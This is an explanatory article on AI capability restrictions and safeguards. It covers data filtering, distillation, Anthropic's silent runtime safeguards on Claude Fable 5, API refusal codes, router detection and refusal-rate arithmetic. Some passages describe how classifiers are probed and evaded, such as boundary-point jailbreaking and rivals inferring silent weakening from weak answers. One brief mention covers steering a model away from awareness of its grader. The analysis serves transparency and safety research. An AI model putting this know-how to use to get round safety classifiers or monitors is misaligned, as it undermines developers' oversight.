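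The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. A much bigger drawback is that the developer must do it before training, so anyone who wants to remove a subject from a finished model this way must train a new one. This helps an outsider interpret an announcement. A developer could plausibly put a new classifier in front of an existing model within a few weeks, as Anthropic did in the summer of 2026, but it could not filter the pretraining data of a model already on sale.

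Filtering reduced the targeted knowledge without any visible loss of unrelated abilities such as common-sense reasoning. The reduction was hard to measure because models can often guess multiple-choice answers. Always picking the longest of the four options in WMDP-Bio gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that showed the model each option separately, then compared how probable the model found each one. On that harder test, the filtered models did no better than chance.

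So filtering lowers capability, at least for factual knowledge in fairly small models. But a model can still use facts it never learned if they are included in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions with the help of an AI model, and the filtered models did well when given a passage containing each answer. Circuit breaking made them worse at using such passages, and models with both safeguards resisted a wider range of attacks. None of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with these passages.

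This weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could train a model without the dangerous knowledge and connect it to a specialist database only for trusted customers. The model would be the same for everyone, and an access rule would decide who could use the database with it. A thief who copied only the weights would get much less than from a model that has the knowledge and relies on a classifier, which the company switches off for vetted customers.

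The researchers also tried to teach models false biology, on the theory that wrong beliefs would be harder to overwrite than ignorance. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that text resembling real biology helped the models guess better.

These results may not apply to leading commercial models. The models in the study were far smaller, and the team did not train them to compete even with the best of their own size. A larger model might work out more of the missing facts from the remaining data. The questions also tested knowledge related to weapons, which is only part of what someone would need to build one. Several large developers say they filter their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none of these statements gave precise details of what the company had removed or how well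 the filtering had worked. Anthropic, for example, says it used "deduplication and classification" to clean the data for Opus 5, which does not reveal whether it excluded any dangerous subject.

### Distillation into a new model

In distillation, one model (the student) learns to imitate the text or probabilities that another (the teacher) produces. Companies commonly use it to make cheaper models. It may also make unlearning last longer. A teacher that has been through unlearning may still have the knowledge hidden in its weights, but a student that starts with fresh weights learns only from the teacher's output. If dangerous facts no longer appear in that output, the student has little opportunity to learn them.

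The published evidence is still small in scale. O'Brien and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Lee and colleagues that used distillation on filtered data to suppress capabilities. The largest model had 500 million parameters, and the fine-tuning attacks stopped at 500 steps, a twentieth as many as in *Deep Ignorance*. The method appears promising, but the experiment does not show how it would perform on a model hundreds of times larger.

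Distillation takes more computation than unlearning, because the teacher must generate a large amount of material and the student must then learn from it. The student may also lose some useful ability, particularly if it is smaller than the teacher.

### A smaller or differently built model

A developer can also limit capability by offering a smaller model, which has fewer weights to store knowledge and skills. Smaller models are usually cheaper to run, but they lose useful abilities along with dangerous ones, so a model too weak to write an exploit will probably be worse at ordinary programming too.

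Anthropic's models give a rough idea of the difference that size makes, though the company does not publish their sizes. CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can plan and carry out multi-stage cyberattacks. Claude Sonnet 5, which belongs to a cheaper line than the Opus models, completed 3.3% of the challenges. Opus 4.8 completed 24.4% and Mythos 5 completed 47.0%. These models also differ in their training, so size cannot account for all of the gap.

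Changes to a model's architecture can set firmer limits. Opus 5 produces only text, so no prompt can make it output a photograph directly. It could still write a program that draws a picture or call another system that generates one, so a product with several tools may not share the model's limits. Because an architecture change normally requires substantial new training, it is unlikely to explain a restriction that appears overnight and disappears a week later.

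### Claude Opus 4.7: an attempt to reduce one capability

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026, it said it had tried to weaken the model's cyber capabilities during training: "we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". It wrote that they were less advanced than those of Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time. In the same announcement, Anthropic introduced two product-layer measures: safeguards that detect and block high-risk cybersecurity requests, and a verification programme for security professionals.

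In *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*, an article for the technology site ITPro, Bathgate wrote that Anthropic had "toned down" the model's cyber uses. That reasonably describes the blocks, but it goes further than the company's statement about training, which the title quotes. The word "experimented" leaves open whether the attempt worked. "Differentially" means that Anthropic wanted to reduce cyber skills relative to the model's other skills, so both could still have grown somewhat.

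Test results are ambiguous about whether training selectively reduced Opus 4.7's hacking ability. Anthropic describes the model as notably better than Opus 4.6 at advanced software engineering. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, thezvi reports 73% for Opus 4.7 and 74% for Opus 4.6. A successful selective reduction would look like this, with programming improving and hacking not. But on the Firefox test that Anthropic also used for its Mythos models, the share of attempts that made partial progress rose from 22.8% for Opus 4.6 to 45.2% for Opus 4.7.

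The next table gives the share of attempts on the Firefox test that ended in a complete exploit. The figures come from different releases, and Anthropic may have changed some of the test conditions between them.

| Model | Complete exploits |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 72% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.4% |

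If the earlier tests also consisted of 250 attempts, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice and Opus 4.7 three times, too few to show a difference. Comparing Opus 4.7 with a version trained in the same way but without the attempted reduction would settle the matter, but Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether such a version exists. A recovery test would also help. If the skill came back after very little training, that would suggest Anthropic had suppressed it rather than prevented the model from acquiring it.

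Opus 4.7 also launched with a new tokenizer, which gives outsiders firmer evidence that the weights changed. A tokenizer divides text into tokens, and the new one can produce up to 35% more of them from the same text. A model's weights include a separate set of numbers for each token it recognises, so a new tokenizer normally requires at least some new training. Customers can see the change in their bills, which confirms that they are using a different model but is not evidence that the model is worse at hacking.

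As with Fable 5.1, the blocks can hide progress from anyone who tests only the public product. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 is somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests when safeguards are off, but that the two models perform comparably when they are on.

Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5, released in July 2026, on cybersecurity tasks. The model still did far better than Opus 4.8 on the Firefox test, probably because it had become better at programming and at long tasks generally. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version on simulated company networks and found it about as capable as Mythos 5. Leaving out specialised training therefore did not prevent the skill from developing. Filtering the pretraining data might also be harder here than in biology, because a model needs much of the same knowledge to find and exploit software flaws as it does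 to write and repair software.

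## Hidden interventions that run only on some requests

Some safeguards are hard to classify as either a change to the model or a control around it. A developer can interfere with a model only while it works on certain topics, without changing its stored weights or how it answers other requests. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with such a safeguard in June 2026 and agreed to replace it about a day later.

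### Three ways to weaken an answer

Such a safeguard needs a detector to pick out the requests it applies to. The detector can be a classifier like those in front of Fable 5, and its result for a request, x, works as a switch:

g(x) = 1 if the classifier flags x, and 0 otherwise

When g is 0, the model runs normally. When g is 1, the software alters the model's input or its internal computation, and the same model still writes the answer.

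*Prompt modification* alters the input. Suppose a user asks how to split the training of a large language model across thousands of chips. The software could add a sentence that the user doesn't see, such as "Give a general overview and leave out implementation details." A fixed system prompt could contain the same sentence, but it would then apply to every request. Prompt modification is easy to build because an engineer only has to write some text, but it is fairly unreliable. The model may not follow the instruction when the user presses for detail, or may repeat it when asked what its instructions are.

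A *steering vector* alters the activations. To make one, researchers typically run the model on two contrasting sets of text, such as superficial technical answers and thorough ones, and record the activations in one layer of the network. They average each set and subtract one average from the other:

v = (average for superficial answers) − (average for thorough answers)

While the model runs, the software adds this list of numbers to the layer's normal activations, h:

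h′ = h + g(x) · α · v

Here α sets the strength of the steering. The later layers work with h′ instead of h, so the change affects the text. If g is 0, h′ equals h and steering has no effect. A small α may also have no effect, and a large one can make the text incoherent. Developers also use steering for research. In tests on coding tasks, Anthropic steered Mythos 5 away from awareness that a grader would score its work, and the model communicated differently.

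An *adapter* supplies extra weights. A layer multiplies its input by a large table of weights, W, and the adapter adds a correction built from two much smaller tables, B and A:

W′ = W + g(x) · BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter in which B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows adds only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of that total. The developer keeps W fixed and trains B and A, for instance on deliberately basic answers about training large models. The software can then apply the adapter to one request and skip it for the next. An adapter can shape behaviour more precisely than a single sentence or vector, but it requires training examples.

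The same adapter becomes a model-level change if the developer permanently adds BA to W and stores the sum, because every request then runs on the altered weights. If the developer keeps the adapter separate, a thief who copies the original weights can leave it out, just as they can leave out a steering vector. A separate adapter or a steering vector therefore offers no more protection against theft than an external classifier, even though it acts inside the model.

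### Fable 5's safeguard against AI development

The system card that Anthropic published with Fable 5 on June 9 described new limits on requests "targeting frontier LLM [large language model] development." Its examples were the design of training infrastructure and of AI chips. Anthropic was concerned about speeding up other developers whose models might pose similar risks without similar safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but Anthropic reasoned that the ban would not stop developers who were willing to break it.

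*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay written the day after the launch, quotes the original passage in full. Unlike the measures for cybersecurity and biology, "these safeguards will not be visible to the user", and Fable would not hand the request to another model. The safeguards would instead limit Fable's effectiveness through "methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Parameter-efficient fine-tuning usually means training adapters. The passage did not specify which methods Anthropic was using or how it detected the requests.

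Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It could still affect a large share of those organisations' requests. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations and they sent average amounts, the safeguard would weaken the responses to 30% of their requests. The true share is probably lower, because companies that develop AI are likely to be heavier users than average.

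Anthropic did not mention any of this in the launch post. It listed only the three areas with a visible fallback and said that Fable performed like Mythos 5 whenever no fallback occurred. A silently weakened session involved no fallback, so a reader would have assumed it had full performance.

The passage was on page 13 of a 319-page document, and researchers found it within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that people who often disagree about AI policy objected, including open-source researchers and safety specialists who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, asked in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* why Anthropic had not used a classifier to downgrade these requests openly, as it did in other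 areas.

Anthropic adopted that approach late on June 10, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8, with a notice each time. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's statement that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". The reversal made the restriction visible but did not lift it, and Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop it entirely.

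Anthropic revised the system card on June 11. The safeguards section now describes only the fallback and no longer lists the three methods, though a changelog at the front records that the behaviour changed. A later section on the model's welfare still describes the first version as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", which supports the view that the stored weights stayed the same. That section also says that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model, although Anthropic found no increase in apparent distress with the version it launched. The reasoning failures suggest that it is hard to weaken one skill in a running model without disturbing others.

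### The arguments over silence

The main security argument for hiding an intervention is that a visible block helps attackers get past it. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* gives the example of boundary-point jailbreaking, a method from the UK AI Security Institute. The method repeatedly alters a prompt and uses whether the classifier flags each version to decide which one to develop further. It found jailbreaks that worked across many requests against earlier Anthropic classifiers. If the safeguard only makes the answer somewhat worse, the attacker has to judge the quality of every answer, which is slower and less certain.

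Anthropic gave a related reason for originally choosing an invisible safeguard. Users can probe a visible one, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. The company said it could target an invisible one more narrowly and launch it sooner, with very few false positives. This fits the safety margin argument, since a developer needs less margin when attackers can't easily find the boundary. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives once the safeguard was visible, so some people probably lost access to Fable for harmless work that the invisible version would not have affected.

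But nobody outside the company could check the claim that there were very few false positives, because the people affected would not have known. Users who see a block can complain about it, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* says such complaints made Anthropic's earlier classifiers more precise. When a safeguard is silent, the developer loses that source of correction. The developer could also extend the safeguard to new topics, and users would notice at most that the model seemed worse.

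One reader who commented on the essay reported being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The work was good enough that the reader would not have known without the notice. This is only one anecdote, but it illustrates that users may learn little from an answer's quality about how their request was handled.

When a safeguard runs without notice, users also have reason to suspect it when they get an ordinary weak answer. In an Anthropic test of how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model, Opus 4.7 averaged a speedup of about 51 times and the newer Opus 4.8 only about 33 times. The transcripts showed that Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of follow-up improvements, although its best attempts came close to those of Opus 4.7. The processor also affects the result. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of about 35 times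 for Opus 4.7, before it standardized the type of processor used in the test. A researcher who got a similarly disappointing result from Fable in June could not have told whether the cause was the model's tendency to stop early, the processor or a hidden safeguard.

This uncertainty affected people the measure was not meant for. AI safety researchers often train and modify language models, and the essay describes several who hesitated to use Fable because they couldn't tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard. Understanding AI reports a similar worry that a hidden intervention could lower scores on academic benchmarks without anyone knowing.

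It is less clear how well silence would have worked against the rivals Anthropic had in mind. Another commenter predicted that well-resourced developers would study the pattern of weak answers and learn to treat them as refusals. Someone replied that a person who has never seen Fable's full-strength work has nothing to compare the weak answers with. Both points have some force, but a large AI company could at least compare Fable's answers with its own experts' work on tasks it understands well, which an independent researcher usually cannot afford to do. The essay also asks why Anthropic did not use silence against cyberattacks and biological weapons if it is so much harder to defeat, a question Anthropic's published explanation does not answer.

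The case against silent interventions seems stronger, because their benefit depends on rivals failing to notice them, while the loss of trust extends to everyone whose work is near the boundary. When Fable returned on July 1 with its new cyber classifier, Anthropic again promised a notice for each blocked request. Alberto welcomed this in *Fable is Back*.

### Three questions to ask about a safeguard

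Anthropic lists access controls, safety training and offline monitoring alongside Fable's classifiers. A steering vector that runs on 0.03% of requests has no obvious place in a list of techniques like this, or in a simple division into model and product. It is more informative to ask whether a measure changes the stored weights, whether it applies to all requests or only some, and whether the user is told.

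The table applies them to the measures described so far. The last column shows whether users are notified at the time of the request, because they can't tell from a system card whether a measure applied to a particular answer.

| Measure | Stored weights changed? | Which requests? | User told at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Yes | All | The refusal is visible, its cause is not |
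| Safe-completion training | Yes | All | Not necessarily |
| Unlearning or filtered pretraining data | Yes | All | No |
| Fixed system prompt | No | All in that product | Usually not |
| GPT-5's router at launch | No | Varies by message | Many users did not realise |
| Fable 5's cyber classifier | No | Flagged ones | Yes |
| Mythos 5's access tier | No | All from approved customers | Yes, through the product name |
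| 30-day logging | No | All | No, only in the published policy |
| Fable 5's AI-development safeguard, June 9 | Apparently not | About 0.03% | No |
| The same safeguard after the reversal | No | Flagged ones | Yes |

"All" in the third column means that every request runs on the altered weights or under the same rule, though the effect may be limited to a few topics. For example, a model with refusal training uses its new weights to answer a question about cooking, even if the training doesn't change the answer.

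A product can show a notice without withholding or weakening anything. During the 2024 US election, Anthropic showed a banner that directed people with election questions to sources such as TurboVote. The banner left the weights unchanged, applied to only some requests and was visible, so the three questions have the same answers for it as for Fable's cyber classifier. Those answers describe how a measure operates, but an observer still has to check how it affects the response.

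Whether users are told can also depend on how they reach the model. Anthropic's own apps show a notice when they fall back from Fable to another model. Its main API, by default, blocks the request and returns a reason to the software that sent it. A company that builds a product on this API can pass the reason on to its customers, or it can retry with another model without telling them, in which case they may not know that a safeguard was triggered.

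Fable's June 9 combination of unchanged weights, few affected requests and no notice is the hardest for an outside observer to detect. Even a good statistical comparison of the model's answers would not reveal the intervention unless some of the test prompts set off the detector.

Announcements often cover several measures, and the questions need separate answers for each one. For instance, OpenAI's October 2025 work on sensitive conversations combined retraining, which applied to every request, with redirection of only some messages. In other cases, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, the published information isn't enough to answer the first question.

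## What refusals and response data reveal about their source

Someone using a chat app sees little more than the text of a reply. A programmer who sends the same request through the API also receives data about the reply, such as why it ended, how many tokens the model processed and which model wrote it. Product-layer measures often leave traces in this data, whereas refusal training changes only the text.

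The table lists the main traces. Each has other possible causes, so two or three together are much better evidence than one.

| Trace | What points to a product-layer measure | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop code or error code | A value the provider reserves for safety blocks | A restriction on the account rather than on this request |
| Policy category | A named area, such as biology | Harmless work that resembles that area |
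| Fixed refusal text | The same words for unrelated requests | A model with training or instructions to use a set phrase |
| Answer cut off midway | A safety code at the end of the partial text | A length limit or a lost connection |
| Token counts | Input but no output | A technical fault |
| Billing | No charge for a request the model received | Other refund rules |
| Delay | A longer wait for the first words | Heavy traffic or longer reasoning |
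| Name of the answering model | A different name from the one requested | A general name that the provider now points to another model |

### What Anthropic's API returns

According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a safety classifier stops a request to Claude, the API returns a successful response rather than an error. The stop code, which gives the reason the answer ended, is "refusal". In Anthropic's example, the response is empty and uses 412 input tokens and zero output tokens. A model that declines has to write its refusal, so it normally uses at least a few output tokens.

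Another field gives the policy category, of which there are currently five: cybersecurity, biology, the development of competing AI models, attempts to extract Claude's internal reasoning, and a general category for other harms. Anthropic describes an empty field as a normal, permanent value, so an empty category doesn't show that the model itself declined.

The list of categories was shorter when Fable 5 launched. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide Anthropic published that day, listed only cybersecurity, biology and reasoning extraction. It had no category for AI development, and Anthropic was then still limiting such requests silently. A programmer who checked every response for a category would have found no trace of that safeguard, because response data can reveal only the measures that the developer has chosen to report.

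A missing charge is further evidence that a classifier blocked a request, but a charge does not rule this out, because some blocks are now billed. At launch, Anthropic did not charge for any request that a classifier blocked before the first word of output. It now charges for these blocks in biology, AI development and reasoning extraction, where it measures few false positives, and says this is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Blocks before any output remain free in cybersecurity and the general category.

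A classifier can also interrupt an answer that has already begun. Anthropic then charges for the input and the text already sent, and advises programmers to discard that text. An answer that reaches its length limit also breaks off partway, but with a different stop code. Empty replies are ambiguous too. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* describes cases where Claude returns nothing because it has judged its turn complete, often after using a tool. These replies have the stop code for a normal ending.

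If the programmer has turned on automatic fallback, the response names the model that wrote the answer, marks where one model took over from another, and lists each attempt with its token counts. In one of Anthropic's examples, which uses illustrative figures, the same short request counts as 535 tokens for Fable 5 and 412 for Opus 4.8. A sudden change in the count for the same request can indicate a change of model, since a new model may come with a new tokenizer, as Opus 4.7 did.

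Fallback can also cause a delay. Many products stream their answers, displaying the text as the model produces it. When a classifier blocks a streamed request at the start, the user waits for the failed attempt before the second model begins. Bricken and colleagues wrote that, at launch, such a stream contained no marker of the switch, so a programmer had to check the list of attempts at the end. The current version puts a marker first.

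After a conversation falls back, Anthropic's software sends later messages in that conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those messages have no takeover marker because no classifier stopped them. A tester who asks about malware and then about cooking may get both answers from Opus 4.8 and wrongly conclude that Fable is poor at cooking. The model name and list of attempts still show that the fallback model answered, and starting a new conversation for each question avoids the problem.

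### Whether Claude's own refusals share the code

The stop code is most useful if it appears only when a classifier intervenes. Anthropic's documents appear inconsistent on whether it does. In June, Bricken and colleagues distinguished classifier blocks from model refusals but wrote that both produce the code "refusal". An older Anthropic page for programmers explained the code as "The model declined to fulfill the request" and did not mention classifiers.

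Anthropic's current documentation distinguishes classifier interventions from the model's own refusals. *Handle streaming refusals* describes three cases. When a classifier intervenes, the API returns the stop code "refusal". When a request fails the API's input or copyright checks, it returns an error. When the model itself refuses, the refusal arrives as ordinary text, presumably with the stop code for a normal ending. *Stop reasons and fallback* still summarises the "refusal" code as "Claude declined to respond", but its fuller entry attributes the code to safety classifiers. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, likewise defines the code to mean that a classifier intervened.

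The current text is a better guide than the launch-day tutorial because it is newer and addresses the question directly. So the code "refusal" now indicates a product-layer block. Anthropic does not explain whether the API changed after June or the tutorial was wrong, so today's definition may not apply to records from Fable's first weeks.

If an ordinary refusal lacks the code, that is good evidence that no classifier gave the final refusal. It is weaker evidence that the developer trained the model to decline, because the refusal may instead come from the system prompt or, after a fallback, the second model.

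### Equivalent fields from other providers

AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* shows that customers who buy Fable 5 through Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, get the same stop code and a policy category. Its example has an empty answer but counts one output token, so a tester should not require a count of zero. The response can also include a credit token, a code that reduces the cost of retrying on another model if the customer uses it within five minutes. AWS issues this credit when Fable refuses a request, so it is another sign of a block.

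Bedrock's general interface uses other codes. AWS's *MessageStopEvent* includes "guardrail_intervened" and "content_filtered" among the reasons an answer can end. In Strands Agents, the first means that a guardrail policy stopped the answer, and the second means that safety mechanisms filtered it. A cloud platform can therefore have its own filters, so a refusal there may not come from the company that made the model.

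OpenAI returns a "cyber_policy" error when its cybersecurity safeguards act on certain API models. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily revoke access when suspicious activity passes a threshold. A customer's whole organisation can lose access unless it gives OpenAI a separate identifier for each user. OpenAI also checks individual requests from customers whose data it does not retain, and for them the same error can appear partway through an answer.

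The error shows that a measure outside the model blocked the request, but the cause may be either the request itself or the account's earlier behaviour. A harmless follow-up request helps distinguish the two. If it fails with the same error, OpenAI has probably restricted the account or user. If it succeeds, the first request was more likely the trigger.

OpenAI's apps show fixed messages instead of codes. One is "This content can't be shown". Another is a notice that extra safety checks may take time, with an offer to use a faster, less capable model. The wording depends on the request and on recent activity in the account, and OpenAI notes that some apps still show older versions. These messages are easy to recognise, but a list of them soon goes out of date. Anthropic likewise warns programmers not to rely on the exact wording of its explanations.

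### Why the refusal rate is not enough

Without these traces, an observer can count refusals but cannot tell which layer produced them. Suppose the outer layer blocks a share b of all requests, and the model refuses a share r of those that get through. The total share of refusals, R, is

R = b + (1 − b)r

The observer knows R but not b or r, and one equation cannot determine two unknowns.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, published a case in which both numbers are known. They put WildGuard, a filter that reads text, in front of a small open model and sent 100 harmful prompts. The filter blocked 28, and the model refused 34 of the remaining 72. So b is 0.28, r is 34/72 or about 0.47, and

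R = 0.28 + 0.72 × 0.47 ≈ 0.62

The filter produced 28 of the 62 refusals, or 45%. Zhang and colleagues call this its share of the refusals. Very different systems could have produced the same total:

| Blocked by the outer layer (b) | Refused by the model, of those that pass (r) | Total refusals (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62% | 62% |
| 28% | 47% | 62% |
| 50% | 24% | 62% |
| 62% | 0% | 62% |

The same problem affects comparisons over time. Suppose the total rises from 62% to 80% after a safety announcement. If the developer changed only the filter, it must now block about 62% of requests instead of 28%. If the developer only retrained the model, the model must now refuse about 72% of what reaches it instead of 47%. Both explanations fit the new total, as do many combinations of smaller changes.

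Zhang and colleagues could separate the layers because their filter replaced the model's answer with a fixed sentence. They counted every exact copy of that sentence as a block and used another AI model to identify refusals among the remaining answers. Searching for similar sentences would have been less reliable because the model's own refusals can resemble the fixed one. Evaluators who don't run the filter often don't know the sentence's exact wording. On Anthropic's API, the stop code serves the same purpose as the fixed sentence if the test does not use fallback.

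The filter's share varied greatly with what it was able to read:

| What the filter received | Blocks per 100 prompts | Model refusals per 100 prompts | Filter's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing harmful, because the harmful part was outside what it could read | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The prompt as the attacker sent it | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41 to 45% |
| A plain version of the request that no deployed filter would have | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

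The middle row covers two models and two kinds of test prompt. In the last row, the evaluators gave the filter information that an attacker would withhold, so only the first two results could occur in a real product. All three used the same filter, models and set of harmful requests, and would have the same description in an ordinary results table.

Another comparison in the paper shows that filters can differ greatly in usefulness even when the refusal totals are similar. With one filter in place, a system refused 100 of 100 prompts, and the filter blocked 99 of them. With another, it refused 91, but the filter blocked none and the model produced every refusal.

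These shares show which layer issued a refusal but don't measure how much harm it prevented. In the first example, the model might have refused some of the 28 blocked prompts anyway. Without the filter, total refusals could have been anywhere from 34 (if the model had answered all 28) to 62 (if it had refused them all). The higher part of that range is more likely, because *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that filters caught requests the model would refuse more often than requests it would answer.

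Fallback changes the calculation. If the second model refuses a share f of the requests it receives, the user sees

R = bf + (1 − b)r

Suppose f is 25% and the other figures stay the same. The second model then refuses 7 of the 28 blocked prompts, and total refusals fall from 62 to 41. The filter is as strict as before, but an observer who counts only refusals might think the developer had relaxed it.

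### An exam-question test of Fable 5

A small self-published study, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, shows what testers can learn when blocks are easy to identify. The tester chose 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, by taking the first 15 in each of eight subjects. The tester sent each question separately to Fable 5 through Claude Code, with the instruction to reply with only the letter of the answer, then did the same with Opus 4.8.

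| Subject | Fable 5: blocked | Opus 4.8: blocked |
|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Total | 43 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

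One of the blocked biology questions was about natural selection among giraffes. The uneven results match the wide safety margin that Anthropic described for biology. The 36% total combines subjects with no blocks and one in which every question failed.

The study attributes the blocks to the classifier partly because Opus 4.8 answered every question. This rules out a general fault in the questions or the test software, but Fable is a different model, so in principle its training could have caused the difference. The form of the response is stronger evidence. Each blocked question produced an error message about Anthropic's usage policy instead of a refusal written by the model, and the tester's software sorted the results by that message. No computer security questions were blocked, but this shows only that exam questions on the subject did not set off the classifier, and a request to write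 an exploit might have.

With only 15 questions per subject, the exact percentages are uncertain. If the classifier's true block rate for school biology questions were 82%, it would still block all 15 about one time in 20. The study stresses that the classifier blocked school biology more often than virology, but if the true rates were equal, a gap at least as large as 15 against 11 would arise by chance about one time in ten. The questions were also the first in each list, not a random sample.

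Nobody appears to have reviewed the study independently, and it records only one configuration on a single, unstated date. The study warns that its rates may not hold if Anthropic adjusts the classifier. Anthropic's August 2026 update, which reduced biology fallbacks, probably made the biology results outdated. They are best read as a record of an early version of Fable's safeguards.

### ChatGPT's safety router

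In September 2025, ChatGPT users found a product-layer measure by examining response data that the app did not normally display. OpenAI had already announced the general idea in a blog post that month, which, according to The Decoder, described routing sensitive conversations to other models as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress". *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) dates the post to September 2.

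On September 27 a user reported on X that ChatGPT was sending some messages to a model other than the one selected. The evidence was data that accompanied the answers. Lex published a longer analysis of 48 exchanges the next day. In the rerouted exchanges, one field showed that an "auto-switcher" was active and another listed the answering model as "gpt-5-chat-safety", which users could not select in the app. The Decoder reports that users also found a second name, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", which seemed to appear when a request might concern something illegal.

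OpenAI responded on September 28. In a statement that Willison reproduced, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the company had begun testing a safety router. When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations. The switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

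Turley's statement describes a broader trigger than "acute distress", but it does not confirm the internal names users had found or give the rules for switching. The phrase "previously undisclosed" in the title of Lex's analysis is only partly right. OpenAI had announced the routing, but it did not notify users when it happened, and they had not been able to learn its full scope.

Lex also claims that any emotional or personal wording triggered the switch. In the clearest example, the user made two requests to condense the previous reply. The selected model answered the plain request, but ChatGPT switched models when the user added praise and called the chatbot "Nexus". This is suggestive, but it is one pair of requests from one user's conversations, and earlier messages might have affected the result. The analysis also focuses on exchanges that triggered the router, so it is a poor basis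 for estimating how often emotional messages pass without a switch. The model names are much better evidence than Lex's account of the rules.

After OpenAI updated the default model on October 3, a more cautious reply could result from either the router or the update. Users could not tell which from the tone alone, so the name of the answering model became more useful.

### Rerouted requests to GPT-5.3-Codex

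OpenAI used similar routing for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it released in early 2026. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes two safeguards. The company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those to steal login details. It also used classifiers to detect suspicious activity and rerouted high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI expected the rerouting to affect a very small portion of traffic and acknowledged that legitimate work might trigger it.

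In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a user describes working with the model from the morning until it suddenly became slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logs, where an entry from February 12 listed the answering model as "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11", a dated version of GPT-5.2. The user later reported that the problem had returned, even after verifying their identity with OpenAI.

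The log is good evidence of which model answered, but not of why that model was used. A likely reason, based on OpenAI's description of its classifiers, is that the company still applied some checks to whole accounts at the time, though it planned to move mostly to checks on individual requests. A programmer could therefore lose access to GPT-5.3-Codex for ordinary work because of earlier activity on the account. Affected users could regain access through OpenAI's programme for verified security work.

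The change in speed was a useful reason to investigate but poor evidence by itself. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, another user estimated that the new model was about three times slower than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, and suspected heavy demand on launch day. Someone who knew only that Codex had slowed down could have blamed the load, the new model or a switch to an older one.

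At first, only a test version of OpenAI's command-line tool notified users when OpenAI rerouted their requests, although API request logs already showed the name of the model that answered. OpenAI said that notices would reach its other Codex products within days. Until then, users without notices had to check the logs to learn that GPT-5.2 had answered.

The logs also help to tell the two safeguards apart. If a refusal is logged under GPT-5.3-Codex, it probably comes from that model's training or instructions. If the log shows GPT-5.2, the router has redirected the request, whether the older model helps or declines. But OpenAI assigns these names, so if it retrained GPT-5.3-Codex and kept the name, the log would look the same.

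## Statistical tests for a change in the served model

A model name in the logs is only the provider's label, and a reseller can advertise one model while running a cheaper one. The answers give independent evidence, because changing a model's weights also changes its token probabilities. The difference may be too small to notice in one answer, but statistical tests can detect it across many.

### Comparing two sets of answers

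The tester needs a *reference sample* of answers from an earlier date or from a known copy of the model. The tester then sends the same prompts to the API with the same settings and collects new answers. The new answers will differ somewhat from the reference sample even if nothing has changed, because the software picks tokens at random. The tester therefore checks whether the two sets differ more than two sets from one unchanged system normally would.

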